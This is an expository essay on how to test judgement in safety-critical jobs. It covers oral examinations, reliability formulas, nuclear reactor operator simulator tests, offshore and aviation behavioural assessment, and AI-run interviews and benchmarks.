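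*Structured approaches to improving outcomes of oral exam in medical and paramedical education* (Torab-Miandoab, Ghafourifard and colleagues, 2026) reviews 102 studies, 58 of them on structured examinations. It reports a median reliability of 0.75 for structured orals, with individual values from 0.52 to 0.99. Reliability here is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently the parts of an examination rank the same candidates. An older overview, *Assessment formats in dental medicine* (Gerhard-Szep, Güntsch and colleagues, 2016), gives reliabilities of 0.65 to 0.88 for structured orals and 0.24 to 0.50 for conventional ones.

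A high alpha can mislead when one examiner marks every part. If she forms an opinion early and marks everything to match it, the parts will agree almost perfectly, so a value of 0.99 should make a designer suspicious. Agreement between examiners who mark independently is better evidence. Only 15 of the 102 studies in the review reported it, with values from 0.47 to 0.82.

The review also attributes 84.1 per cent of the variance in scores to differences in examiners' severity, without linking the figure to a particular study. This can't be typical of structured orals, because it would leave at most 16 per cent of the variance to differences between candidates, and a single mark could not have a reliability above 0.16. Severity might have this much effect where each candidate meets one untrained examiner, so the figure is a useful warning, but it is not a sound estimate for structured orals.

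Correlations between oral marks and marks on other tests range from 0.10 to 0.74. The review's abstract gives this range for practical stations alone, but its results section also includes written papers. Torab-Miandoab and colleagues conclude that orals assess distinct skills such as reasoning and communication, which is plausible, but unreliable oral marks would also correlate weakly with other tests.

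Canadian data suggest that unreliable marks explain little of the difference between doctors' results on written and practical examinations. Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (2007), in *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints*, studied doctors who had taken both a written examination and one in which they saw 20 actors playing patients while trained doctors observed. Overall marks on the two correlated at 0.40, or 0.47 after correction for unreliability, so the examinations would have ranked the doctors quite differently even if both had been perfectly reliable. The same correction raised the correlation between marks for communication with patients and marks on the written examination only from 0.14 to 0.23.

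### Why one case is not enough

Someone who handles one case well may do badly on the next, a finding known as case specificity. Gerhard-Szep and colleagues explain that problem-solving depends heavily on the context and on what the person knows about it. An evaluation lead who used to run computer networks may ask at once who else is connected, but overlook the wrong conclusion a release committee will draw from a late report. Examiners who use only one case can't tell whether her success came from judgement or from her old job.

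The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability improves as examiners add cases. If *r* is the reliability of one case and *n* is the number of cases, the reliability of the total mark is

*R* = *n r* / (1 + (*n* − 1) *r*)

Solving for *n* gives the number of cases needed to reach a target:

*n* = *R* (1 − *r*) / [*r* (1 − *R*)]

If one case has a reliability of 0.30 and the whole examination must reach 0.80, a common minimum for important examinations, the examiners need (0.80 × 0.70) ÷ (0.30 × 0.20) = 9.3 cases, which rounds up to ten. If one case has a reliability of 0.40, they need (0.80 × 0.60) ÷ (0.40 × 0.20) = 6 cases.

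| Reliability of one case | 3 cases | 6 cases | 10 cases | 16 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

Gerhard-Szep and colleagues cite a case-based written examination in which going from 7 questions to 12 raised alpha from 0.7 to 0.8, the increase the formula predicts.

Torab-Miandoab and colleagues say that a reliability of 0.80 requires 6 to 10 "cases or examiners". This range matches the calculation, but cases and examiners are not interchangeable. As an invented example, suppose that when one examiner marks one case, 30 per cent of the variation in marks comes from candidates' general ability, 45 per cent from how well the case happens to suit each candidate, and 25 per cent from the marking. Adding a second examiner on the same case halves only the marking error and raises reliability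 from 0.30 to 0.34 (30 ÷ 87.5). Adding a second case with its own examiner halves both kinds of error and raises reliability to 0.46 (30 ÷ 65). With only one case, reliability cannot exceed 0.40 (30 ÷ 75), however many examiners mark it.

With ten cases and a different examiner for each, reliability in this example is 0.81, and doubling the number of examiners adds only about 0.03. An organisation short of staff could therefore use one examiner per case, record everything, and have a second person mark a sample of the recordings, mainly to catch examiners who mark harshly or help too much. If the same examiner examines a candidate on all ten cases, her severity doesn't average out.

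The formula assumes that the cases are about equally good and that marks on different cases are correlated only because of the candidate's ability. It doesn't show whether the cases cover the job. Ten variations on the isolation request would probably produce more reliable marks than ten cases from different parts of an evaluation lead's work, but they would reveal less about how she does the rest of her work.

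### Licence actions and complaints

Structured interviews, which are similar to scenario-based oral examinations, predict supervisors' ratings about as well as knowledge tests do. In medicine, researchers can check oral examinations against a stricter measure, regulators' records of which doctors they have disciplined.

The largest study that separates oral from written results is Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2017), *Effectiveness of Written and Oral Specialty Certification Examinations*. They followed 49,278 doctors who began training as anaesthetists in the United States between 1971 and 2011. To become certified, the doctors had to pass a written paper, which mainly tested knowledge, and then an oral examination on clinical scenarios, which tested their judgement and how they adapted to unexpected changes. By May 2014, regulators had taken action against the licences of 2,142 of these doctors.

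The hazard ratios in the table compare the rates at which doctors in each group received a first licence action. Doctors who passed both examinations at the first attempt are the reference group, with a ratio of 1. The ratios are adjusted for sex and for whether the doctors studied in the United States or abroad.

| Examination result | Doctors | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both at the first attempt | 28,300 | 1 |
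| Passed both after repeating one or both | 13,388 | 1.19 to 1.59, depending on which they repeated |
| Passed only the written paper | 1,842 | 3.51 (2.87 to 4.29) |
| Passed neither | 3,036 | 3.60 (3.14 to 4.13) |

(The other 2,712 left training early.) Doctors who passed the written paper but not the oral had about 3.5 times the risk of those who passed both, and about the same risk as those who passed neither. Passing or failing the oral therefore helped predict risk in a way that passing or failing the written paper did not. Few other tests of judgement have evidence of this kind.

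Several things besides judgement could explain part of the gap. Doctors without certification may end up in different jobs, with different patients and supervision. Follow-up began at the start of training, so some doctors may have got into trouble before they were due to take the oral, and that trouble may have kept them from passing it. Doctors had to pass the written paper before taking the oral, so the study can't show what an oral would predict alone. Reducing the written result to a pass or a fail also loses information. Zhou and colleagues note that, among specialists in internal medicine, higher written marks were associated with fewer licence actions. The certifying board paid for the study, and several of the study's authors were board employees or directors.

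The effect of the examination results stayed similar when the researchers left out cases involving substance use. Substance use was the most common reason for the more serious actions, and it seems to have little to do with how someone answers a clinical scenario. The effect was also similar among the 21,627 doctors with training reports on file, after allowing for whether any report was unsatisfactory. An unsatisfactory report by itself roughly tripled the risk.

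Licence actions are rare, at two or three new cases a year per thousand doctors. In the group with the highest rate, men who did not finish training, about 83 per cent could expect a 30-year career without one. An oral result can therefore indicate differences in risk across a large group, but it is poor evidence that a particular doctor will face action. The most common reasons for action included malpractice, unprofessional conduct and breaches of the regulators' own rules, few of which have much to do with overlooking a distant consequence.

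Studies of other specialties have similar findings, but they don't separate the effect of the oral exam from the rest of certification. *Association Between American Board of Surgery Initial Certification and Risk of Receiving Severe Disciplinary Actions* (2020) covers 44,290 surgeons. Those who tried and failed to become certified had 2.49 severe licence actions per thousand person-years, against 0.77 for certified surgeons. A study of 35,321 emergency doctors examined the association between American Board of Emergency Medicine certification and severe actions. It excluded anyone disciplined before graduating from training, which partly addresses the concern that earlier trouble explains the association. Doctors who never became certified still had the highest rate of severe actions.

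In the Canadian study, which used complaints instead, Tamblyn and colleagues followed 3,424 doctors in Ontario and Quebec through their first 2 to 12 years of practice. Regulators upheld 696 complaints against them in that time. For each examination score, the table shows its reliability and how many times higher the complaint rate was among doctors who scored two standard deviations lower.

| Score | How examiners obtained it | Reliability | Complaint rate |
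|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical decisions | Written cases | 0.64 | 1.51 |
| Communication | Watching doctors with actors | 0.41 | 1.38 |
| Knowledge | Multiple choice | 0.91 | 1.25 |
| Problem-solving | Short written answers after seeing an actor | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Taking a history and examining | Watching doctors with actors | 0.66 | 0.98 |

The communication score still predicted complaints after the researchers controlled for the written decision score, so the live examination added predictive information. But the problem-solving score, which sounds closest to judgement, had no predictive value. Unreliability doesn't explain this, because the communication score was less reliable and still predicted complaints. Tamblyn and colleagues suggest that the written cases were better predictors because their designers had concentrated on decisions that doctors often get wrong and that affect patients.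 If they are right, which decisions are examined may matter more than whether candidates speak or write.

The criterion may also favour communication, because patients can complain about a rude doctor more easily than about a mistake they never learn of. Similarly, an outside organisation can't complain about damage from someone else's test if it hasn't noticed the damage. The communication score came from only three or four cases per doctor and had a reliability of 0.41. The researchers recommend 10 to 14 cases for pass-or-fail decisions, which by the Spearman–Brown formula would raise the reliability to between about 0.67 and 0.74, still below 0.80.

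### What examiners respond to besides the answer

A halo effect occurs when an examiner's opinion of one quality influences their judgment of the others. For example, an examiner who admires how clearly a candidate describes the network may assume she also considered the second team. First impressions can also outweigh later ones. Marking each part as soon as the candidate finishes it reduces these effects, and a new examiner for the next case starts without the earlier impression. Thiessen and colleagues cite evidence that using several independent examiners makes marks more reliable and objective.

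Severity is easier to detect, because an organisation can compare its own examiners' average marks on the same case. In South Africa, one examiner told Dawood and colleagues that some fellow examiners had a reputation as "hawks", and a candidate complained that two people had made the same mistake in the bedside examination with different results. These are only two accounts, and the candidate was speaking in a focus group of four. Torab-Miandoab and colleagues report agreement rising from 0.49 to 0.82 after examiners had training or a standard procedure. But training can also teach examiners to share a prejudice, so better agreement doesn't prove that the marks are fairer.

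Fluency is the most worrying influence on grades, because candidates for senior safety jobs are often good talkers. Morlock, Rampf and colleagues (2026) tested its effect in *Assessment consistency in special care dentistry*. They filmed actors playing two candidates who discussed the same patient, an 85-year-old man with dementia who had lost his dentures. One candidate reasoned well but seemed hesitant. The other was confident and likeable, but set vague goals and paid too little attention to risks. Twenty-four dentists from 15 university departments graded both videos from 1 (excellent) to 5 (fail). They had a structured model answer, but no training in marking this examination and no special expertise in such patients.

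| | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant candidate, good reasoning | 23 | 1 | 0 | 1.04 |
| Confident candidate, weak reasoning | 0 | 11 | 13 | 2.54 |

At least 23 of the 24 dentists preferred the hesitant candidate, yet the published coefficient of agreement was −0.019, which would normally mean no agreement. Morlock and colleagues attribute this to there being only two performances and very little spread in the grades.

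A simpler explanation that fits the numbers is that the calculation swapped the examiners and the performances. An agreement coefficient compares the differences between the things measured with the noise in measuring them, and here the things measured should be the two performances. Treating the 24 examiners as the things measured and the two videos as the instruments gives −0.019. That result means that no examiners were consistently stricter than others across both videos, which is desirable. With the performances as the things measured, the same grades give about 0.88. Two performances are too few to make that figure reliable either, but a coefficient like −0.019 is a reason to check the table of grades before dismissing the examiners.

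The study gives some support for using model answers, but fluency may still have raised marks. Eleven dentists gave the confident candidate a 2, and the study had no video of the same weak reasoning delivered hesitantly to show how much the delivery helped. The effect of the model answer is also uncertain because no group of dentists marked without it. An organisation could film its own pair of candidates for the isolation request in an afternoon and use the videos to train examiners.

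Accent and command of the language can change marks in the same way. Thiessen and colleagues list language skills, along with fear, appearance and clothing, among the things that can distort a mark for clinical decision-making. There is little evidence for a remedy, although Torab-Miandoab and colleagues report that racial differences in grading shrank after standardisation. One inexpensive check is to have a second examiner mark a written transcript and see whether candidates with a foreign accent score higher than they did in the oral examination. If the job involves persuading people over a bad phone line, clear speech is a relevant skill, but it should have a separate mark.

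Nervousness came up in 42 of the 102 studies in the review. Familiarity with the format may help, since one reported pass rate rose from 75 to 100 per cent over repeated assessments, though those candidates may also have learned more. Practice is unfair if only some candidates get it, so every candidate should see a sample case and its marking guide and have a chance to rehearse. They should also know how much detail examiners expect, because candidates in South Africa were unsure about this.

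Examiners often help nervous candidates, and a prompt such as "And who else might be using the network?" can be worth two marks. Torab-Miandoab and colleagues recommend limiting prompts to clarification and documenting them. But both candidates and examiners in South Africa complained that the structured format left them too little interaction. A reasonable compromise is to ask "Is there anything else?" once after each open question, in the same words for everyone. This gives a nervous candidate time without giving away an answer.

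### Examinations run by AI

Ten cases are expensive because of the examiners' time they require. An AI system could ask every candidate the same questions in the same words, as many times as needed, and produce a full transcript for people to check.

Stuart, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *Beyond the Resumé*, built such a system for job interviews. One AI model asks the questions, and a separate judge model estimates how likely the applicant is to be low, medium or high on each quality the employer lists. The judge model updates these probabilities after every answer and gives its reasons.

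The researchers tested the judge by inserting extra exchanges into short interviews. Some exchanges contained boasts without evidence and others were irrelevant, so neither kind should have changed the judge's estimates. One version, which worked out its estimates afresh each time, passed only 2 per cent of the boasting tests. It did no better on the irrelevance tests, so its estimates were probably unstable rather than swayed by boasting. Another version, which also received its own previous estimates, passed all the boasting tests and 98 per cent of the irrelevance tests.

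For the main trial, the researchers combined 30 real résumés with invented ability profiles to make 180 simulated applicants. After 12 questions, the system picked the right profile from six options in 76.1 per cent of cases. Using the résumé alone, it was right in 16.7 per cent, the same as guessing.

GPT-5 played all the applicants as well as the interviewer and the judge, so the judge may have recognised its own way of describing a strong or weak candidate. Stuart and colleagues call the simulation a coarse indicator. They also told the simulated applicants to answer only what the interviewer asked. That was sensible for their purpose, since it kept the applicants from giving their profiles away, but in the isolation request the examiner most wants to find the candidate who raises the second team without being asked.

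An AI judge would also mark every case for every candidate. If it gives higher marks to a certain style of answer, the bias will not average out over ten cases as it might with ten examiners, yet the marks will look very reliable. An employer could check for this bias by having the AI and trained examiners separately mark the same recorded candidates, including a hesitant one who reasons well and a fluent one who reasons poorly.

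## Simulators and observed exercises

In a simulator, candidates have to act while alarms sound and colleagues ask questions, rather than only describe what they would do, as in an oral examination. The operating test for American reactor operators is the best-documented example, because the regulator publishes its rules and audits its own tests.

### The operating test for reactor operators

The test has two parts. In the first, the walkthrough, the applicant carries out separate tasks in the control room and around the plant while an examiner checks each step. A new reactor operator does eleven such tasks on plant systems. In four to six of them, the usual route through the procedure is blocked and the applicant has to find the alternative. In the second part, a crew works through three to five scenarios in a simulated control room.

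The rules are in the NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors*, whose current edition dates from 2021. A scenario normally lasts 60 to 90 minutes and runs roughly like this:

1. The crew takes over as if at a change of shift. A briefing covers the reactor's power, the equipment that is out of service and the work that is due. Some of this will matter later and some won't.
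2. Two to four smaller things go wrong, for example a faulty instrument or a slowly growing leak.
3. A major fault, such as the loss of the plant's outside power supply, shuts down the reactor and takes the crew into the emergency procedures.
4. At least one more failure complicates the emergency, and it has to affect the crew's choice of strategy.
5. The simulator stops, and the examiners ask follow-up questions about what they saw.

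Plant staff play the people the crew telephones, and may give only the information the crew asks for. Each scenario must be new or substantially changed, and must include at least two events that were not in the plant's last two examinations.

A crew has one supervisor and two operators. Applicants for an operator's licence take each operator position at least once. Applicants for a senior licence who have not been operators do at least one scenario as supervisor and one as operator. A crew of two operator applicants and one such senior applicant therefore normally needs three scenarios, with a stand-in supervising while the senior applicant works as an operator.

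### Critical tasks and their limits

Every scenario includes at least two critical tasks, which are actions essential to safety that have a stated limit beyond which they count as failed. Under the NRC's conditions, the crew must have a cue that action is needed, the crew must be able to see the effect of acting or not acting, success must be possible, and examiners must be able to observe the action and measure it against the limit.

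The limit is easy to get wrong. In one NRC example, an operator must start a pump if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch. The operator could wait until the pressure reached zero and still comply, so the task also needs a lower pressure by which the pump must be running. The NRC prefers limits based on the plant itself, such as the point at which it loses a safety function. If no such limit is suitable, the chief examiner and the plant may agree on a reasonable time.

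Examiners are not allowed to use "understands the significance of the alarm" as a standard, because they cannot see understanding. This rule makes marking more consistent, but a crew can pass a critical task by following the procedure without knowing why the step matters. The follow-up questions can reveal some of these gaps in understanding, but they have to relate to something the examiner observed.

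Examiners can also add a critical task after the scenario if an applicant's mistake created an unplanned danger. This rule is useful for testing systems-level judgement because it lets examiners penalise harmful side effects that were not on their original list.

### Marking one person in a crew

Each applicant normally has the same examiner in every scenario. The examiner compares the applicant's actions with a list of expected ones and notes any differences. Afterwards the examiners meet to agree on which critical tasks the crew completed and to discuss shared mistakes. They assign each mistake, which the NRC calls a performance deficiency, to the skill it reflects and lower the applicant's score for that skill.

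Two kinds of deficiency are more serious. A critical deficiency involves failing a critical task. A significant deficiency is a mistake that causes an avoidable reactor shutdown or safety-system start, an unplanned power change of more than 10 per cent, or an avoidable emergency declaration at one of two specified levels. Reducing power in a controlled way as a precaution does not count as a significant deficiency. Without that exception, applicants would learn that they lose marks for being cautious.

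If a colleague stops an applicant from making a mistake, the examiner marks the applicant as if the mistake had happened, and works out what would have followed. The mark then doesn't depend on having an alert colleague. But at work, a colleague's check is one of the safeguards, and someone with good systems-level judgement would help keep it working. An employer who adapts this rule should also credit the colleague who caught the mistake.

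As in an oral examination, an examiner's strictness does not average out if the same person marks every scenario. The NRC also forbids the plant to record video or sound of the test, partly for security. If an applicant disputes a mark, reviewers have the examiners' notes and the simulator's data, but they cannot watch the performance again.

### The first two years under the revised standard

The NRC reviewed all 75 operating tests given between April 2022 and April 2024, the first two years under the revised standard. Examiners had recorded 11 critical deficiencies and 27 significant ones. Over almost the same period, 883 applicants took 74 examinations, so there was roughly one critical deficiency for every 80 applicants. The low count could mean that the applicants were very well prepared or that the scenarios were too easy to expose weak applicants. In either case, a test that nearly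 everyone passes can do little to rank them.

The NRC found one error in grading a critical deficiency. The examiner had combined several mistakes into one critical deficiency instead of assessing each separately, which left the applicant's scores too high. The applicant had worked through the emergency procedures too slowly and had not stopped the emergency injection of water in time. In some reports of significant deficiencies at one plant, examiners explained which criterion applied but not what the applicant had done.

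The NRC also audited 14 of the tests in detail and found two critical tasks that nobody could fail. In one, the crew had to do the task before a certain reactor instability started, but the simulator may not have been able to reproduce that instability. In the other, the crew had to do the task before completing a certain step in the procedure, but the scenario made it impossible to complete that step without doing the task first.

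An employer learns nothing from a pass on a task that nobody can fail. Suppose that 80 per cent of applicants are competent, that all of these pass a properly designed task, and that half of the others fail it. A pass then raises the chance that an applicant is competent from 80 to 89 per cent. If nobody can fail the task, the chance stays at 80 per cent. The record shows a pass in both cases, so a reader will overestimate how much the applicant has demonstrated.

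Six time limits in three of the tests had no obvious basis. For two of them, the only recorded reason was that management had agreed. An unjustified limit can make a pass or a fail misleading. In a hypothetical example, fuel is damaged after 14 minutes unless the crew restores cooling. A crew that takes 17 minutes would pass under a 20-minute limit despite the damage, while one that prevents the damage by finishing in 12 minutes would fail under a 10-minute limit. A 14-minute limit would make the result depend on whether the crew prevented the damage, and the examiners could defend it to a candidate who missed it.

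The auditors also found two places where examiners should have marked a task as critical but had not. No applicant had made a mistake on the task, so this did not affect the results. The NRC staff now recommend stating in the standard that it must be possible to fail a critical task, and requiring examiners to record the basis for any time limit.

### The Vogtle candidate

A case at the Vogtle plant in Georgia shows how much a result can depend on the marking. *Commendable Effort* (Lochbaum, 2015) describes a class of twenty who began nearly two years of full-time preparation for a senior operator's licence. Ten completed it and took the NRC's examinations in 2011. One failed both the operating test and the written test, and six failed only the written test.

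A candidate who has passed one part can ask the NRC for permission to retake only the other. The company planned to ask for this for all six, but the NRC discouraged it from doing so for one of them, Charlissa Smith. The other five retook only the written examination, while she had to take both parts again. In 2012 she passed the written examination and failed the operating test. (Lochbaum dates the retake to 2011, but a passage he quotes from the later legal decision gives 2012.)

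Smith appealed, and an internal NRC review upheld the result. She then appealed to the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, which hears disputes over NRC licensing decisions. A three-member panel held a two-day hearing in July 2013, with 180 exhibits from the two sides. In March 2014, the board found that NRC staff had changed the scoring procedure and applied stricter criteria to Smith than to the other applicants in her class, which it called arbitrary and unjustified. It concluded that she would have passed under the criteria used for the others, and the NRC issued her licence as the board directed.

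The six split results could mean that the operating and written tests measure different abilities, or just that the written test was harder to pass. Ten pass-or-fail results are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. The NRC would need to compare applicants' marks on both tests, corrected for unreliability. The board attributed Smith's failure in 2012 to the grading, so her case does not show that a person's skill in the simulator varies greatly from year to year.

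The NRC set up a team of six to carry out a wider review, which the board had not ordered. In November 2014 the team made 23 recommendations on consistent testing and grading, waivers, appeals and the make-up of examination teams. By June 2015 the NRC had adopted 22 of them, three with changes, and was dealing with the other separately. In the previous edition of the standard, *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors*, Kolb and Scheetz (2017) attribute most of that edition's changes to the team's report. These included clearer rules for waivers and appeals, and changes meant to make simulator grading more objective.

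No applicant asked for an informal review of a critical or significant deficiency in the first two years under the current edition. This is weak evidence that grading has improved, since there were only 38 such deficiencies to dispute. Another organisation could guard against a case like Smith's more directly by fixing the scoring rules before the first candidate arrives. It could also record the exercises and have a second examiner, who doesn't know any earlier result, mark a sample of the recordings.

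### Offshore managers in simulated emergencies

The drilling rig Sea Gem collapsed in 1965, killing 13 people, and since the 1970s British law has required a registered manager to be in charge of each offshore installation. After the Piper Alpha disaster, Lord Cullen recommended that operating companies consider command ability when choosing these managers and give them regular practice in emergency decisions. The industry then developed a standard for assessing how the managers control emergencies.

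In a typical assessment, the candidate directs a team in a mock control room through about three simulated emergencies, such as a gas explosion, a blowout or a collision with a ship. Staff in another room play the coastguard, the crews of nearby vessels and the company's managers ashore, speaking by radio and telephone. Assessors judge whether the candidate keeps the installation ready for an emergency, assesses the situation and acts on it, maintains communications, delegates, manages the team, and copes with stress.

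In *Personality and Emergency Command Ability* (1996), Rhona Flin and Georgina Slaven, who studied offshore managers for the British safety regulator, compared about ninety managers' answers to a personality questionnaire with assessors' ratings of them in simulated emergencies. They reported few clear relationships, so a questionnaire is a poor substitute for the exercise. But the study used the exercise ratings as its standard, so it cannot show whether those ratings predict how managers behave in a real emergency. This is hard to check because very few managers will ever face one.

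The format could easily include effects on other installations. If the fire is on a neighbouring platform while the candidate's own is running normally, the candidate faces the same decision as the managers of Claymore and Tartan. The assessors can then see whether the candidate asks where the oil is going, which a fire on the candidate's own platform would not reveal.

### Behavioural markers for airline crews

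Airlines also assess pilots on skills other than handling the controls, such as situation awareness. Examiners cannot see situation awareness directly, so they learn to rate behavioural markers, which are observable actions or remarks that are signs of a skill. For example, a co-pilot might warn that there isn't enough fuel for a second attempt at landing.

European researchers developed NOTECHS, a marker system for rating pilots, in the late 1990s. Its four categories are cooperation, leadership and management, situation awareness, and decision-making. These contain 15 elements, each with examples of good and poor behaviour. Instructors rate pilots on a five-point scale from very poor to very good.

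In the main trial, 105 instructors from 14 airlines rated the captain and first officer in eight filmed simulator scenarios. Flin and colleagues (2003) reported that about 80 per cent of the instructors were consistent in their ratings. On average, their ratings differed by less than one point from those agreed by a group of trained experts. This is good enough for discussing a flight with its crew, but less reassuring for a licensing decision, because "poor" and "acceptable" are also one point apart.

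A similar system for anaesthetists gives a clearer idea of how closely raters agree. Fletcher and colleagues (2003) had 50 consultants rate eight filmed scenarios after a few hours of training. Agreement on the individual elements ranged from about 0.55 to 0.67, on a scale where 0 means ratings as scattered as random ones and 1 means identical ratings. At this level of agreement, an employer should average several raters' marks before rejecting anyone.

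Agreement between raters also doesn't show that the crew would do as well on another day. Brannick, Prince and Salas (2002) found that instructors agreed reasonably well about a crew's performance within a simulator scenario, but that crews' performance varied a good deal from one scenario to another. Oral examinations are affected by the same case specificity. Given this variation, three to five scenarios are few. Each contains several events, but these are not independent, because an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

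Under NOTECHS, an instructor may also fail a pilot on these skills only if the instructor can show how the pilot's behaviour endangered the flight or could have done so. This protects pilots from failing because an instructor dislikes their manner. To use the same rule for safety staff, examiners would need to trace possible harm beyond the candidate's own team. Otherwise, a candidate who never asks who else uses a network would pass whenever nothing visibly goes wrong.

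### Best and usual performance

Like the American army's hands-on tests, a simulator exercise measures something close to people's best performance, but employers depend mostly on usual performance. Paul Sackett and colleagues (1988) compared the two among more than a thousand supermarket cashiers. They measured best performance by timing cashiers who were trying to process a standard trolley of goods as quickly and accurately as possible, and usual performance from the speeds the checkout system recorded during ordinary work. The two were only weakly related, so the fastest cashiers in the test were often not the fastest at work.

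Beus and Whitman (2012) combined studies of how performance under observation relates to performance in ordinary work, and estimated the correlation at about 0.42. At that correlation, if an employer compares two randomly chosen people, the one who does better under observation will also do better in ordinary work about 64 times in 100. Few of these studies were about safety work, so this is only a rough guide.

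The pace of a simulator test may widen the gap. The NRC advises examiners to avoid long pauses between events, because applicants expect something to happen and waiting may put them under undue stress. This is fair to applicants, but the steady pace keeps them more alert than an operator is likely to be in the ninth hour of a quiet night shift.

Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015) recorded 33 real incidents with cameras on the helmets of commanders from six British fire services. The commanders later watched the film and explained their decisions. Official guidance told them to assess the situation, make a plan and then carry it out, but they most often went straight from assessment to action and showed little sign of considering the consequences.

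Some of this may have been quick, unspoken expertise, since a commander who has attended hundreds of house fires can foresee the effects of opening a door without putting them into words, even when watching the film later. The commanders also knew they were being filmed, so even these films may show them performing better than usual.

In a second study, Cohen-Hatton and Honey (2015) tested whether training could change this pattern. One group of commanders received the standard training. The other also learned to ask, before acting, what they wanted to achieve, what they expected to happen, and whether the benefit justified the risk. The researchers tested both groups on a house fire, a road accident and a burning skip, first in a virtual environment and then with new exercises on a training ground. A third experiment used a real fire in a house. In all three experiments, the commanders who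 had learned the questions were more likely to make explicit plans and think ahead.

An employer could use this result in training or in assessment. The questions are cheap to teach and seem to help. But candidates who have just learned them will also do better in an assessment, and the experiments do not show whether they still ask the questions at work a year later. To find out, the employer has to observe ordinary work. Airlines do this by putting trained observers in the cockpit on normal flights and promising not to use anything the observers record against the pilots. The promise makes pilots more likely to behave as usual, but it also prevents the airline from using the observations to decide who keeps a licence.

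### Consequences or procedures

The NRC's scenarios do test some consequences that appear later and in another part of the plant. In one example, a pump that supplies cooling water trips during a routine test. The crew takes it out of service but learns that it would still be available in an emergency. Later the reactor shuts down, a second pump trips, and the crew has to remember the first pump and restart it. The NRC also encourages scenario authors to let one failure cause or worsen another. It says a scenario's difficulty comes mainly from how much analysis and how many actions it requires.

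The scoring puts more weight on carrying out procedures. Most critical tasks arise in the emergency procedures. An event counts towards the required number of equipment failures only if the applicant does something that examiners can check, usually by operating the controls. An event does not count if the applicant only phones someone else to act. The NRC accepts that such a call may show understanding, but the examiner needs to know whether the applicant can operate the plant. This rule is reasonable for a reactor operator, but for an evaluation lead, or a manager on a platform next to a burning one, the call may be the most important action.

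The requirement for visible feedback is an even greater limitation. Declaring the right level of emergency cannot be a critical task, because the simulator does not show the applicant whether the declaration was correct. Stopping the oil on Claymore would probably fail the same condition. The manager knew about the fire and could have stopped the pumps, and an examiner could have set a time limit. But Claymore's instruments probably did not show whether its oil was reaching the fire. Many decisions have effects elsewhere that the person making them cannot see, which is why people overlook those effects.

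The operating test therefore provides good evidence about how applicants handle interactions within one plant over an hour or so, but much less about how they handle effects that reach other organisations or appear weeks later. To test for that, an examiner needs to drop the feedback condition and score what the applicant could have foreseen at the time.

### The 2026 guidance for new reactor types

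New kinds of reactor may depend less on their operators, so the NRC has published separate guidance on licensing those operators. Under *Operator Licensing Programs* (2026), companies can propose their own tests instead of using the methods described above. They must base the tests on an analysis of the job, show which test covers each task, and list any knowledge or skills that no test covers. Examiners in any field could usefully make the same list, because it would show if nothing in the examination tested effects on other teams.

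The NRC also gives more attention to the thinking that simulators require. It distinguishes how closely a simulator looks like the plant, how closely it behaves like the plant, whether it includes the same tasks, and whether it requires the same communication, awareness and decisions. A simulator that requires less thought than the real job may be less useful for examining candidates. By this reasoning, a few desktop computers and telephones could simulate the isolation request better than a perfect copy of someone's office, as long as the candidate has to find out the same things as in the real job.

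Some new designs may leave the operator only a couple of tasks that are important to safety. The NRC allows companies to include these tasks in every test, although candidates will then know what is coming. This is sensible if the aim is to check that every operator can do them. It would not work for testing systems-level judgement, because candidates who already know which connection matters don't have to find it.

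Companies must have a plan for checking that their tests are valid, and the minimum is evidence that the content matches the job. The NRC rules out the most direct check, which is to license all applicants regardless of score and see who does badly, because some of them would probably fail in ways that endanger the public. It accepts that companies may have to build up evidence on later performance over time. A new test can therefore go into use with a good account of how experts designed it but no evidence yet that it predicts performance.

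The guidance is less demanding about pass marks. A company has to justify a pass mark only if it is below 80 per cent, because the NRC already accepts 80 per cent for existing reactors. But scoring 80 per cent on an easy test may be easier than scoring 60 per cent on a hard one. The 80 per cent mark is therefore open to the same objection as time limits that rest only on an agreement.

### The isolation request as an exercise

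An employer could run the isolation request as an exercise of about two hours. The candidate sits at a desk with email, a telephone and an ordinary day's work. The engineer's message arrives among twenty others, with nothing to mark it as important. Three members of staff in other rooms play the contractor, the second team and the monitoring staff. They answer questions truthfully but volunteer nothing. The examiners keep a timeline, hidden from the candidate, of what would be happening on the network.

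The critical tasks could be as follows.

| Critical task | Limit | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Make sure the second team knows about the change | Before that team starts work on an open network | From then on, its tests could reach real computers without the missing safeguard |
| Tell the monitoring staff that outside traffic may be real | Before the network opens | From then on, they would dismiss a genuine warning |
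| Arrange for someone to check that the network is sealed again | Before anyone next relies on the isolation | From then on, others would act on a false belief |

Each limit is the moment when harm becomes possible, so nobody has to choose an arbitrary number of minutes. But a candidate who refuses the request never opens the network and so cannot fail any of the three tasks, which is the same fault that the NRC's auditors found. The examiners need to give a separate mark for the harm a refusal causes, and to include the second version of the case, in which approval is sound. Before using the exercise, they should have one colleague try to pass it and another try to fail it.

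The two hours should include long stretches of routine work, despite the NRC's advice to keep events coming. Candidates will still know that someone is assessing them, but they will have to decide for themselves when to stop and think, as they would at work. With one examiner and three role players, the exercise takes eight hours of staff time per candidate and covers only one case. It therefore makes most sense for the few people who have already done well on a set of shorter oral cases.

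## What tests of AI models show about testing judgement

Researchers have given AI models many of the written tests described so far, usually as benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A model can take a knowledge test, a script concordance test and an open-ended test of systems thinking in an afternoon, while few employers could ask a hundred safety engineers to take all three just to see whether the scores agree. If a model does well on one test of judgement and badly on another, the two tests may not measure the same thing.

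A gap between one model's scores on two tests is weak evidence by itself, because the second test may simply be harder. A change in which of two models scores higher is stronger evidence, because a harder test lowers both models' scores, but difficulty alone doesn't explain the change in order.

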